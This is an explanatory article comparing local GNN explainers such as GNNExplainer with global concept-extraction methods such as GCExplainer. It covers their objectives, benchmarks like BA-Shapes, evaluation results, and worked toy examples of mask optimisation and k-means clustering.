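# Unsupervised concept extraction compared with local explainers such as GNNExplainer

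## What is the difference between a local and a global explanation?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about graphs. A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as atoms and bonds in a molecule or people and friendships in a social network. A trained GNN computes its predictions using a large set of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from those numbers. Researchers have built many tools for explaining trained GNNs, which differ considerably in scope.

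A local explanation accounts for a model's prediction on one input, while a global explanation accounts for its behaviour over a class of inputs, or over all of them. For example, if a GNN has labelled all 700 nodes of a graph, a local explanation could cover why node 514 got its label, and a global explanation could cover which patterns the GNN uses in general to tell the labels apart.

GNNExplainer (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) became the benchmark local method. It takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions, and returns the small part of the input graph that most influenced that prediction. Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) objected that such explanations are specific to a single prediction, and proposed a global alternative, GCExplainer. It groups nodes that the GNN represents in similar ways and displays a few examples from each group. Each group serves as a concept,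 meaning a pattern that many inputs share and that the model represents similarly. This is called unsupervised concept extraction because nobody has to supply labelled examples of the concepts beforehand.

### How a GNN reaches a prediction

Each node can start with a vector of numbers that describes it, such as a code for the type of atom. In node classification the GNN assigns a label to every node. In graph classification it assigns one label to the whole graph, for instance "mutagenic" to a molecule. In both cases the GNN works by message passing, and Ying and colleagues break each layer $l$ into these steps:

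1. Message. For a node $i$ and its neighbour $j$, the layer computes $m_{ij}^{l} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1}, h_j^{l-1}, r_{ij})$. Here $h_i^{l-1}$ and $h_j^{l-1}$ are the two nodes' vectors from the previous layer, and $r_{ij}$ is the relation between them.
2. Aggregate. The layer combines all the messages that reach node $i$ from its neighbourhood $N_i$, for example by adding them up: $M_i^{l} = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l} : j \in N_i\})$.
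3. Update. The layer computes a new vector for the node from the combined message and the node's old vector: $h_i^{l} = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^{l}, h_i^{l-1})$.

The vector $h_i^{l}$ is the node's representation at layer $l$. After one layer it depends on the node and its neighbours. After two layers it also depends on the neighbours' neighbours, and after $L$ layers it depends on everything up to $L$ steps away. The nodes and edges in that region make up the node's computation graph.

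The prediction for node $v$ is $\hat{y} = \Phi(G_c(v), X_c(v))$, where $\Phi$ is the trained GNN, $G_c(v)$ is the computation graph and $X_c(v)$ is the set of node features inside it. The prediction depends on nothing else, so GNNExplainer only has to consider what lies inside the computation graph. The computation graphs in Ying and colleagues' experiments had fewer than 100 nodes each, but the number of possible subgraphs grows exponentially with the size of the graph, so GNNExplainer has to search for a good one by optimisation.

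In graph classification, the GNN pools the representations of all the nodes before it assigns a label, so the relevant region is the whole graph. The parts that affect the label need not be adjacent.

### BA-Shapes and the other test datasets

An explanation is hard to judge without some idea of what the right one would look like, so Ying and colleagues built graphs in which they knew what determines the labels. The most common of these in this literature is BA-Shapes. It starts from a Barabási–Albert graph of 300 nodes, a kind of random network in which a few nodes have many connections. Ying and colleagues attached 80 "houses" to randomly chosen nodes of this base graph. Each house is five nodes in the shape of a square with a triangle on top. They then added random edges as noise (70, according to Magister and colleagues). The GNN has to sort the nodes into four classes: top of a house,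 middle of a house, bottom of a house, or base graph.

The nodes of BA-Shapes have no features, so the GNN can only tell them apart by the structure around them. Magister and colleagues trained a GNN with three message-passing layers on this task, and it labelled 95.6% of the test nodes correctly. Always predicting "base graph" would score roughly 43%, the share of base-graph nodes in the graph. No two nodes of a house are more than two steps apart, so three layers cover the entire house and some of what surrounds it.

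Magister and colleagues ran both methods on node 514, which is the top of a house in their copy of the graph. GNNExplainer marked a subgraph that contains the middle nodes of the house and part of the base graph. GCExplainer returned the group that node 514 belongs to, shown as several example nodes drawn with their surroundings. The examples show houses and the edge that connects each house to the base graph. Node 514 may not be among them, because the default display shows the nodes most typical of the group. A second display shows the nodes whose representations are closest to that of node 514.

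GNNExplainer's subgraph is a piece of the neighbourhood of node 514, and a reader learns nothing from it about any other house. GCExplainer's groups contain nodes from all over the graph. They also show that the GNN represents nodes on the side of the house nearest the connecting edge differently from nodes on the far side, a distinction the labels do not require.

Both methods have results on other datasets too:

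- BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and has eight classes, which combine a node's position in a house with the community it belongs to. Its nodes do have features.
- BA-Grid, which Magister and colleagues use, has 3-by-3 grids in place of the houses.
- Tree-Cycles is a balanced binary tree with 80 six-node rings attached, and the GNN has to separate ring nodes from tree nodes.
- Tree-Grid is the same tree with 3-by-3 grids in place of the rings.
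- Mutagenicity is a graph classification task with 4,337 real molecules, some of which cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Ying and colleagues call it MUTAG.
- REDDIT-BINARY contains 2,000 Reddit threads as graphs, with users as nodes and replies as edges. The GNN has to tell question-and-answer threads from open discussions.

The houses, rings and grids are motifs, small subgraphs that recur. They serve as the ground truth in the synthetic datasets, and the real datasets have no equivalent. However, planting a house in the data doesn't guarantee that a GNN uses the whole house, since it might get by with only part of it, such as the triangle at the top. *XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that nobody knows in advance whether a GNN predicts from motifs or from some other information in the graph. *GIN-Graph* (2025) likewise separates explaining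 a model from explaining a dataset. The two explanations may still look alike if the model has learned the data perfectly.

### Distinctions that papers often merge

The words "local" and "global" are not used consistently, and it is easy to mistake one contrast for another.

Yuan and colleagues call local explanations "example-level" and global ones "model-level", while Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, use "instance-level" and "model-level". *GIN-Graph* uses "local" and "global" to describe a pattern's size rather than an explanation's scope. A "local" explanation is a small pattern such as a nitro group, and a "global" one is a pattern nearly as large as a typical input graph, though both describe the model as a whole.

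An explanation's scope can also fall between local and global. GNNExplainer can explain a whole class by picking a typical node, aligning the subgraphs for other nodes in the class to that node's subgraph, and taking the median as a prototype. Ying and colleagues call this a global explanation of the class, but they demonstrated it on only ten instances at a time. Magister and colleagues doubt that it can handle many more, because aligning graphs quickly becomes computationally demanding.

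What an explanation consists of is a separate matter. GNNExplainer is local and returns parts of the input, while GCExplainer is global and returns concepts, so one could easily suppose that global explanations have to use concepts. XGNN is a counterexample. It trains a second network to build a graph edge by edge. This generator earns a reward when the GNN under study gives the growing graph a high probability of belonging to a chosen class $c$, and when the graph obeys rules such as the number of bonds an atom can form. The aim is to find

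$$G^{*} = \arg\max_{G} P(f(G) = c),$$

where $f$ is the GNN under study: the graph that it assigns most confidently to class $c$. That is a global explanation, and XGNN gets there without grouping any representations.

Concepts can also explain single predictions. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, scored concepts on single inputs to image classifiers, not GNNs. People supplied each concept as a set of example pictures, and the method finds a direction in the model's representations that separates those pictures from others. It then estimates how much that direction contributes to the model's prediction for one image, compared with an uninformative baseline such as a blank image. In three hand-picked photographs of zebras, the score for "striped" rose and the score for "horse" fell as the camera got closer. Averaging such scores over many images gives a global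 explanation. Magister and colleagues come close to combining local and global explanation when they explain a single instance by the group that contains it, which they call "a global explanation for an input instance".

GNNExplainer, GCExplainer and XGNN are all post-hoc, which means they explain a trained model without changing it. Some GNNs instead have explanations built in. Attention networks learn a weight for each edge, which can also serve as a score of its importance. Graph kernel networks learn a set of small graphs and classify an input by its similarity to them.

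Built-in explanations are not automatically global or accurate. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) notes that most of them concern individual predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper about language processing, argue that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. They use attention as their example because several studies had already cast doubt on its interpretability. Ying and colleagues object that attention in GNNs gives an edge the same weight whichever node the GNN is labelling, although the edge may be essential for one node and irrelevant to another.

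| Method | Scope | What it returns | Post-hoc or built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Local, with a mode for classes | Part of the input graph | Post-hoc |
| GCExplainer | Global | Concepts, as groups of example nodes | Post-hoc |
| XGNN | Global | A newly generated graph for each class | Post-hoc |
| Schrouff and colleagues' method (images) | Local, global after averaging | Scores for concepts that people supply | Post-hoc |
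| Graph kernel networks | Global | The small graphs that the model learned | Built in |

### Intuitiveness, coverage and faithfulness

Advocates of each approach argue for it on grounds such as intuitiveness, coverage and faithfulness. An explanation is intuitive if people find it easy to understand. Its coverage is the share of inputs, classes or model behaviour that it accounts for. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes.

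An explanation can have some of these properties and completely lack others. A full printout of a GNN's weights and arithmetic would be perfectly faithful and would cover every prediction, but no one could understand it. A perfect explanation of the prediction for node 514 would leave the other 699 nodes unexplained. Yuan and colleagues say that people may have to inspect a great many local explanations before trusting a model, while global explanations take less work to check but are less precise.

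Intuitive explanations can also be false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. People would do better with this tool than without it, because they could take a sensible-looking explanation as a sign that the answer was right. Yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, so good results in a user study don't establish that an explanation is faithful. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) likewise argues that user studies can measure how well an explanation fits a person's understanding of the model, but not whether it is faithful.

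Broad coverage does not guarantee faithfulness either. The clearest evidence comes from an image experiment in which Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, regardless of their colour. The network labelled every test picture correctly. Its representations still contained the colour, and an established method for testing concepts rated colour as significant in two of the three layers. A complete inventory of the network's patterns would include colour, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the network used it.

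Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to measure, because no one can observe the model's reasoning and compare it with the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available tests as proxies that rely on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. Another difficulty with GNNs is that researchers seldom evaluate local and global explanations together. Proszewska and Siddharth tabulated the evaluations in 19 earlier papers on explaining GNNs. Sixteen covered only local explanations, and three covered only global ones.

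## How does GNNExplainer select the subgraph behind one prediction?

GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the computation graph from which the GNN still makes the same prediction. It gives every edge an adjustable weight, runs the GNN on the weighted graph, and changes the weights step by step until the edges that matter have high weights and the others have low ones. This avoids testing subgraphs one by one. Ying and colleagues derive the procedure from information theory, using some approximations that they can justify only by experiment.

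### The objective

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Let $Y$ be the label of the node, $G_S$ a candidate subgraph and $X_S$ the features of its nodes. The best explanation is the subgraph that maximises

$$MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S).$$

$H$ stands for entropy, which is zero when the GNN puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The first term, $H(Y)$, is the same for every subgraph, because the GNN has finished training and its weights no longer change. Maximising the mutual information therefore amounts to minimising the second term, the conditional entropy:

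$$H(Y \mid G_S, X_S) = -\sum_{c} P_\Phi(Y = c \mid G_S, X_S)\,\log P_\Phi(Y = c \mid G_S, X_S).$$

The whole computation graph might well do best on this measure, so Ying and colleagues also require that $|G_S| \le K_M$, where $K_M$ is a size chosen in advance. (They describe it once as a number of nodes and once as a number of edges.)

Low entropy means that the GNN gives some label a high probability, but that label may differ from the original prediction. With two classes, a subgraph that gives the original label a probability of 0.90 has an entropy of about 0.33, while one that gives it a probability of 0.05 has an entropy of about 0.20. Minimising entropy alone would therefore select the subgraph that reverses the prediction. In the version they run, Ying and colleagues avoid this by minimising cross-entropy, $-\log P_\Phi(Y = \hat{y})$, which is small only if the original label $\hat{y}$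 keeps a high probability. If the GNN has mislabelled a node, a user can replace $\hat{y}$ with the correct label to search for edges that favour it.

### From subgraphs to a mask

A computation graph with 40 edges has more than a trillion subsets of edges, too many to test one by one. Ying and colleagues avoid that search by letting edges be partly present. The adjacency matrix $A_c$ has a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 otherwise. They replace it with a fractional matrix $A_S$ whose entries lie between 0 and 1, with $A_S[j,k] \le A_c[j,k]$, so the method can weaken an edge but never add one.

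They interpret each fraction as the probability that the edge belongs to the explanation, independently of all other edges. The matrix then describes a distribution $\mathcal{G}$ over subgraphs, and the goal becomes a low average entropy:

$$\min_{\mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{G_S \sim \mathcal{G}}\, H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S).$$

Estimating that average would mean running the GNN on many sampled subgraphs. Ying and colleagues run it once instead, on the average subgraph, which is simply the matrix of fractions:

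$$\min_{\mathcal{G}} \; H(Y \mid G = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}}[G_S], X = X_S).$$

The two expressions can differ a lot. Suppose a prediction requires two edges, each with a weight of 0.5. Random sampling would include both edges a quarter of the time, whereas the average graph always contains both at half strength, and the GNN may respond quite differently to half-strength edges.

Ying and colleagues justify the swap with Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a function's values to its value at the average. The inequality requires the function to be convex, and they acknowledge that this condition does not hold for neural networks. Even for a convex function, the second expression would be a lower bound on the first, not the upper bound they call it, because the value at the average is never higher than the average of the values. Minimising that lower bound would guarantee nothing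 about the first expression. The remaining support for the swap is their experimental finding that the procedure, with some added penalties, often settles on good explanations.

In practice GNNExplainer learns a mask $M$, a matrix with one adjustable number per pair of nodes, by solving

$$\min_{M} \; -\log P_\Phi(Y = \hat{y} \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M), X = X_c).$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For example, it turns 0 into 0.5, 3 into about 0.95 and −3 into about 0.05. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the matrices entry by entry. At each step, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each entry of $M$ would affect the loss, then shifts every entry slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Ying and colleagues ran 100 to 300 training epochs for each explanation. The GNN's own weights stay fixed, but its code has to accept fractional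 values for edges.

Although the derivation treats edges as independent, the GNN processes all the weighted edges together. The mask can therefore pick up combinations, such as the edges of a ring that matter only when the ring is complete. The search can also arrive at different masks, and *Knowledge Graphs for drug repurposing*, a review of methods in that field, warns that repeated runs may give different explanations of the same prediction.

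### Selecting node features

When nodes have features, GNNExplainer selects among them with a second mask, $F$. This mask has one entry per feature and is the same for every node in the subgraph.

Setting the unselected features to zero would be the obvious way to remove them, but zero can be informative in its own right. Imagine a feature that is 1 for charged atoms and 0 for neutral ones, and a GNN that relies on an atom being neutral. Replacing the 0 with another 0 changes nothing, so the feature would look irrelevant. GNNExplainer therefore fills in values drawn at random from the data:

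$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F.$$

The formula returns the real value $X_S$ where $F$ is 1 and the random value $Z$ where $F$ is 0. Ying and colleagues limited each explanation to five features.

### The penalties and the final threshold

Without a further constraint, the mask could leave every edge at full strength. Ying and colleagues therefore add 0.005 times the sum of the mask's elements to the loss, so each edge the mask keeps raises the loss slightly. The multiplier for features is 0.1, and they use the same values in all their experiments.

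An entropy penalty on each weight pushes it towards 0 or 1. For a weight $m$, the penalty is $-m \log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$, which is about 0.69 at $m = 0.5$ and falls to zero at both ends. This entropy is unrelated to the entropy of the GNN's prediction.

Training gives each edge a weight, and a threshold on these weights then determines the subgraph. Ying and colleagues search for the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least size $K_M$, drop the edges below it, and keep the connected piece that contains the node being explained. Edges tied at the threshold all stay in. For graph classification, where there is no such node, they keep the largest connected piece. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of explanation methods for drug discovery, lists the arbitrary threshold among GNNExplainer's limitations, because a user who picks a different size gets a different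 explanation from the same weights.

### An invented example

Suppose a GNN has correctly labelled a node as the top of a house, and the node's computation graph has 40 edges. The house has six edges, and a seventh attaches it to the base graph. The probabilities below are made up, and the loss is $-\ln p$ plus 0.005 per edge, ignoring the other penalties.

| Subgraph | Edges | Probability of the label | $-\ln p$ | Size penalty | Total |
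|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full computation graph | 40 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.200 | 0.305 |
| House with its attaching edge | 7 | 0.88 | 0.128 | 0.035 | 0.163 |
| The same without one house edge | 6 | 0.35 | 1.050 | 0.030 | 1.080 |

The house has the lowest total, so GNNExplainer should choose it. Without the size penalty, it would choose the full graph, which gives the label a slightly higher probability. Removing an edge from the house lowers the size term by only 0.005 but raises the fit term by 0.922. With a penalty of 0.005 per edge, removing an edge lowers the total if the label's probability falls by less than about 0.5% of its value, for instance from 0.880 to 0.876.

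GNNExplainer starts from a mask that covers all 40 edges and adjusts it in many small steps, without building such a table. It may get stuck before the mask isolates the house.

### What the 2019 evaluation measured

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on the four synthetic datasets BA-Shapes, BA-Community, Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid. They treated each explanation as a sorting task in which edges inside the planted motif should get higher weights than all other edges. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen motif edge has a higher weight than a randomly chosen other edge. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random weights score 0.5.

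*GNNExplainer: Generating Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* compares the method with two baselines. One uses gradients of the GNN's loss as edge weights, and the other uses the attention weights of a separately trained attention network. GNNExplainer's accuracy was 17.1% higher on average and up to 43.0% higher on Tree-Grid, which the paper describes as the hardest dataset.

Those percentages are relative gains. Both headline figures follow from GNNExplainer's scores in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) and the baselines' scores in *DEGREE* (2023). The 43.0% gain compares GNNExplainer's 0.875 on Tree-Grid with the weaker baseline's 0.612, and the gain over the stronger baseline is 31%. *Preserve, Promote, or Attack?* (2021) assigns the stronger score to gradients rather than attention, so it is unclear which baseline was stronger on Tree-Grid. On BA-Shapes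 and Tree-Cycles, GNNExplainer beat gradients by only about 5%.

Later papers that reran GNNExplainer got lower scores than in 2019. *DEGREE* reports lower scores on all four datasets. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that GNNExplainer does no better than chance on Tree-Cycles.

| AUC | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | Tree-Grid |
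|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, 2019 scores | 0.925 | 0.836 | 0.948 | 0.875 |
| Gradients | 0.882 | 0.750 | 0.905 | 0.612 |
| Attention | 0.815 | 0.739 | 0.824 | 0.667 |
| GNNExplainer in *DEGREE* | 0.832 | 0.750 | 0.862 | 0.842 |
| GNNExplainer in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* | 0.851 | – | 0.509 | 0.573 |

Different GNNs and settings may account for some of this spread, but GNNExplainer's advantage over plain gradients still looks fragile. *Graph Neural Networks Including Sparse Interpretability* (2020) compared the two methods on noisy versions of the four datasets. Gradients classified edges slightly more accurately on three of them, while GNNExplainer recovered a larger share of the motif edges on three. Neither method recovered half of the motif edges on any dataset.

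Ying and colleagues also helped GNNExplainer in the 2019 test by setting $K_M$ to the true size of the motif. This shouldn't affect the AUC, which depends on how the edges rank, not on the threshold. But it does affect the subgraphs they drew as evidence that GNNExplainer finds houses, rings and grids. If a house's edges rank highest and the threshold keeps exactly that many edges, the drawing shows a perfect house, even if the next edge has almost the same weight. The baselines had the same advantage, so the comparison between methods is fair in this respect. However, neither the AUC nor the drawings test whether GNNExplainer can determine how large an explanation should be. For real data, where the right size is unknown, they simply set $K_M$ to 10.

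The planted motif is also the wrong target if the GNN relies on only part of it. If the triangle alone gave the label a probability of 0.88 in the invented example, its three edges would have a total loss of 0.143, lower than the 0.163 for the house. The triangle would then be the correct choice for GNNExplainer, but the evaluation would still count the other house edges as misses.

Researchers disagree about which parts of a real molecule a correct explanation should include. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success that GNNExplainer found a carbon ring along with the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂ in a mutagenic molecule. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, objected that carbon rings are common in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, so they don't distinguish the two classes. In their example, GNNExplainer marked the rings and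 only part of an NO₂ group, which they counted as a failure.

### A prototype for a whole class

GNNExplainer builds a prototype for each class by combining the subgraphs of several nodes. Ying and colleagues choose the subgraph of the node whose representation is closest to the class average as the reference, then align the others to it by matching their nodes to the reference's nodes. Alignment is needed because a computer stores a graph's nodes in an arbitrary order, so two identical house-shaped subgraphs can have quite different adjacency matrices.

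Let $A_v$ and $X_v$ be the adjacency matrix and features of one explanation, and $A^*$ and $X^*$ those of the reference. GNNExplainer looks for an alignment matrix $P$ that minimises

$$|P^{T} A_v P - A^{*}| + |P^{T} X_v - X^{*}|.$$

$P$ assigns the nodes of one subgraph to the nodes of the other, and these assignments can be fractional. The first term is small when the edges match, and the second is small when the features match. If the entries of the aligned matrices are 0 or 1, the median keeps an edge if it appears in most of the explanations.

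The alignment is the hard part because it is closely related to finding the largest subgraph shared by several graphs. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that no one knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly. Nodes of the same class also have different surroundings, and the explanations contain noise. Fractional matching often gives poor solutions on large graphs, and Ying and colleagues rely on GNNExplainer's subgraphs being small enough to avoid this. They say that efficient methods will need more research. In their ten-instance demonstration, the prototype for mutagenic molecules showed an NO₂ group.

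Even when the alignment works, the median can omit a less common pattern. If six of ten molecules were mutagenic because of NO₂ and four because of NH₂, a majority vote could keep the NO₂ group and lose the NH₂ group. So one prototype per class suits classes with a single characteristic pattern.

### Gradients, PGExplainer and SubgraphX

Gradient saliency measures how strongly the GNN's output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input, usually as the squared gradient $\lVert\nabla_x f\rVert^2$, without searching for a subgraph. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, tried this on a toy problem in which a GNN predicts who will catch a disease from whom. When person 1 infected person 2, the saliency map gave high relevance to person 2, because a person who started out sicker would have ended up sicker too. The map correctly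 showed sensitivity, but most people would have wanted to know where the infection came from. Gradients with respect to features also miss edges that have no features, or that all have the same ones, even though the existence of an edge can decide the prediction. Ying and colleagues' baseline avoided this problem by taking gradients with respect to the adjacency matrix. They argue that these gradients are still unreliable, because an edge is either there or not and the gradient may be large only on a tiny stretch between 0 and 1. GNNExplainer also uses gradients, but it follows them over many steps instead of computing them once. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, found that gradient methods were weak on faithfulness and stability, but also that randomly chosen edges sometimes did as well as the established explainers.

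PGExplainer, by Luo and colleagues, keeps GNNExplainer's objective but trains one network to produce the masks for many inputs. For an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ in the explanation of node $v$, the network computes a score from the GNN's representations of the three nodes, $\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi([z_i; z_j; z_v])$, and a high score means that the edge probably belongs in the explanation. The parameters $\Psi$ are the same for every edge and every input, so the trained network can explain a new node without further optimisation. It covers only edges, not node features. Luo and colleagues reported higher AUCs than GNNExplainer's on all four synthetic node datasets, by up to 13.0%, but the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) could not match their results and found GNNExplainer the best method on BA-Community. PGExplainer still returns one subgraph per input.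 Luo and colleagues say it has a "global view" of the GNN because it learns from many predictions at once, but the NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) asked them not to call their work "global explanations".

SubgraphX goes back to searching over actual subgraphs. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) objected that weights on single edges don't add up to the importance of a subgraph, and that the highest-weighted edges may be scattered across the graph. Their method starts from the whole graph and removes nodes one at a time, always keeping the largest connected piece, until the rest is small enough. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which removals to explore further. Each subgraph's score is an estimate of its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what one player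 contributes to a team. To compute it, the method picks a random set of nearby nodes, sets the features of all other nodes to zero, and records how much the predicted probability rises when it restores the subgraph. It averages this over 100 repetitions, so the score reflects what the subgraph adds in many different surroundings, while GNNExplainer only considers the graph under its current mask. On 50 molecules, removing SubgraphX's selection changed the prediction by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer's, though SubgraphX took 78 seconds per molecule and GNNExplainer 16.

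## How does clustering a model's representations produce concepts?

GCExplainer's groups of similarly represented nodes are only useful as concepts if the nodes in a group also share something a person can recognise.

### ACE: concepts from patches of images

GCExplainer adapts ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), a method for image classifiers that Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. They applied it to Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. ACE explains one class at a time, from 50 images of that class:

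1. Segment. ACE cuts each image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It does this three times, into 15, 50 and 80 patches, so as to catch whole objects, parts of objects, and textures or colours.
2. Embed. It resizes each patch to the size the network expects, runs the patch through the network on its own, and records the representation at a late layer.
3. Cluster. It sorts the patches into 25 clusters by the distance between their representations. It keeps the 40 patches closest to the centre of each cluster, and drops clusters whose patches come from only a few images.
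4. Score. It estimates how much each remaining cluster matters to the class.

The score in the last step comes from an existing method called TCAV. Let $h(x)$ be the representation of image $x$, $f_c$ the network's score for class $c$ as a function of that representation, and $v_C$ the direction in which the examples of concept $C$ lie. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_c$ for which a small step in the concept's direction would raise the class score:

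$$\mathrm{TCAV}_c(C) = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : \nabla f_c(h(x)) \cdot v_C > 0\}|}{|X_c|}.$$

A score of 0.9 means the step would help for 90% of the images. It doesn't measure how much the step would help, since a tiny increase counts as much as a large one.

For police vans, the top concepts included the tyres and the police logo. For basketball, the players' jerseys scored higher than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then looked at 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48. A saliency map for one photograph might also have marked a jersey, but it wouldn't have shown that the network generally relied on jerseys to recognise basketball.

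In a test of whether the clusters were coherent, 30 people saw sets of six patches, five from one concept and one intruder. They spotted the intruder 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts assembled by hand. In a test of the scores, removing the five top-scoring concepts from images that the network had classified correctly made it misclassify more than 80% of them.

ACE discards most of the image patches it extracts. Fifty images yield 7,250 patches, but ACE keeps at most 40 in each of 25 clusters, or 1,000 in total. Some clusters also look like duplicates. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similar scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents them differently or ACE should have merged them.

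### How GCExplainer adapts this to graphs

Magister and colleagues replaced the patches with nodes. A patch has to go through the network separately, whereas a GNN already computes a representation for every node, and that representation already reflects the node's surroundings. GCExplainer therefore needs no segmentation:

1. Run the trained GNN on all the nodes, and record each node's representation at the last message-passing layer.
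2. Sort the representations into $k$ clusters with k-means. The user chooses $k$.
3. For each cluster, take the few nodes closest to its centre and draw each of them with every node up to $n$ steps away. The user chooses $n$ as well.
4. To explain the prediction for a particular node, find its cluster and show that cluster's drawings.

K-means looks for $k$ centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that lie as close as possible to the representations. If $c(i)$ is the cluster of node $i$, it tries to minimise

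$$\sum_i \lVert h_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2.$$

The clustering algorithm assigns every node to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average representation of the nodes assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the assignments no longer change.

ACE relies on earlier evidence that distances in the late layers of image networks roughly match people's judgements of similarity. Magister and colleagues applied the idea to graphs, where it has a different justification. Two nodes with identical features and surroundings receive identical messages, so a GNN must give them the same representation. In the drawings for BA-Grid, for example, many of the grids contain two highlighted nodes, because the grid is symmetric and the GNN gives matching nodes on its two sides the same representation. However, a GNN may also give similar representations to nodes with quite different surroundings.

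GCExplainer has no counterpart to ACE's scoring step, so its clusters show which patterns the GNN represents but not how much each pattern affects the predictions. It also clusters the nodes of all classes together, so one concept can contain nodes with different labels.

The drawings are less selective than GNNExplainer's subgraphs because GCExplainer draws everything within $n$ steps, whether or not it matters. In a follow-up paper, *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) list this as a limitation. They suggest drawing only the largest subgraph shared by a cluster's examples, but consider this too much computation even for small graphs. A drawing can also leave out nodes that matter. For BA-Shapes they use $n = 2$, which is enough to show a whole house, but the GNN has three message-passing layers, so nodes three steps away can affect the representation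 without appearing in the drawing.

Graph classification needs an extra step, because the clusters contain nodes while the prediction is about a whole graph. Magister and colleagues count how many of the graph's nodes fall in each cluster. In one molecule with 53 nodes, they found 6 of the 30 concepts, and a single concept covered 33 of the nodes. That concept showed a row of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached, and together with the second most common concept it suggested a ring. The user has to combine the concepts in this way, and the node count is only a rough guide to a concept's importance, since an important structure can be as small as a nitro group, which has just three atoms.

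### A toy case with six nodes

Suppose a GNN gives six nodes the two-dimensional representations below, and we group them into $k = 2$ clusters. Most of the work is arithmetic that a reader can check by hand.

K-means might start with its centres on nodes 1 and 2, at (1, 1) and (2, 1). Node 3 is closer to the first centre and nodes 4, 5 and 6 are closer to the second, so the clusters are {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5, 6}. The centres then move to the averages of these clusters, (0.5, 2.5) and (5.75, 4.75). Node 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it switches clusters. The centres move again, to (1, 2) and (7, 6), and after that no node switches.

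| Node | Representation | Label | Squared distance to (1, 2) | Squared distance to (7, 6) | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | House | 1 | 61 | A |
| 2 | (2, 1) | House | 2 | 50 | A |
| 3 | (0, 4) | Base graph | 5 | 53 | A |
| 4 | (6, 4) | Base graph | 29 | 5 | B |
| 5 | (7, 7) | Base graph | 61 | 1 | B |
| 6 | (8, 7) | Base graph | 74 | 2 | B |

GCExplainer would present cluster A by drawing node 1 first, because it is closest to the centre. Suppose a user asks about a new node at (3, 3). Its squared distance is 5 to the centre of A and 25 to the centre of B, so it belongs to A, and the default display again starts with node 1. The alternative display, which ranks examples by their distance to the new node, would start with node 2.

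K-means can produce different clusters depending on its initialization. On REDDIT-BINARY, Magister and colleagues got completeness scores between 0.938 and 0.948 with the same $k$, and they attributed the variation to initialization.

### Completeness and purity

Completeness is the accuracy with which a decision tree predicts a node's label from its cluster. A decision tree is a classifier that applies a series of simple tests, here to the cluster's number. It must give every node in a cluster the same label, so it is most accurate when it picks each cluster's most common label. In the toy case, it would predict "house" for cluster A and "base graph" for cluster B. These predictions are right for five of the six nodes, so completeness is 0.83. Magister and colleagues train the tree on the clusters and labels of the training data.

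The labels come from the dataset, and the tree does not use the GNN's predictions, so completeness can exceed the GNN's accuracy, as it does on several datasets.

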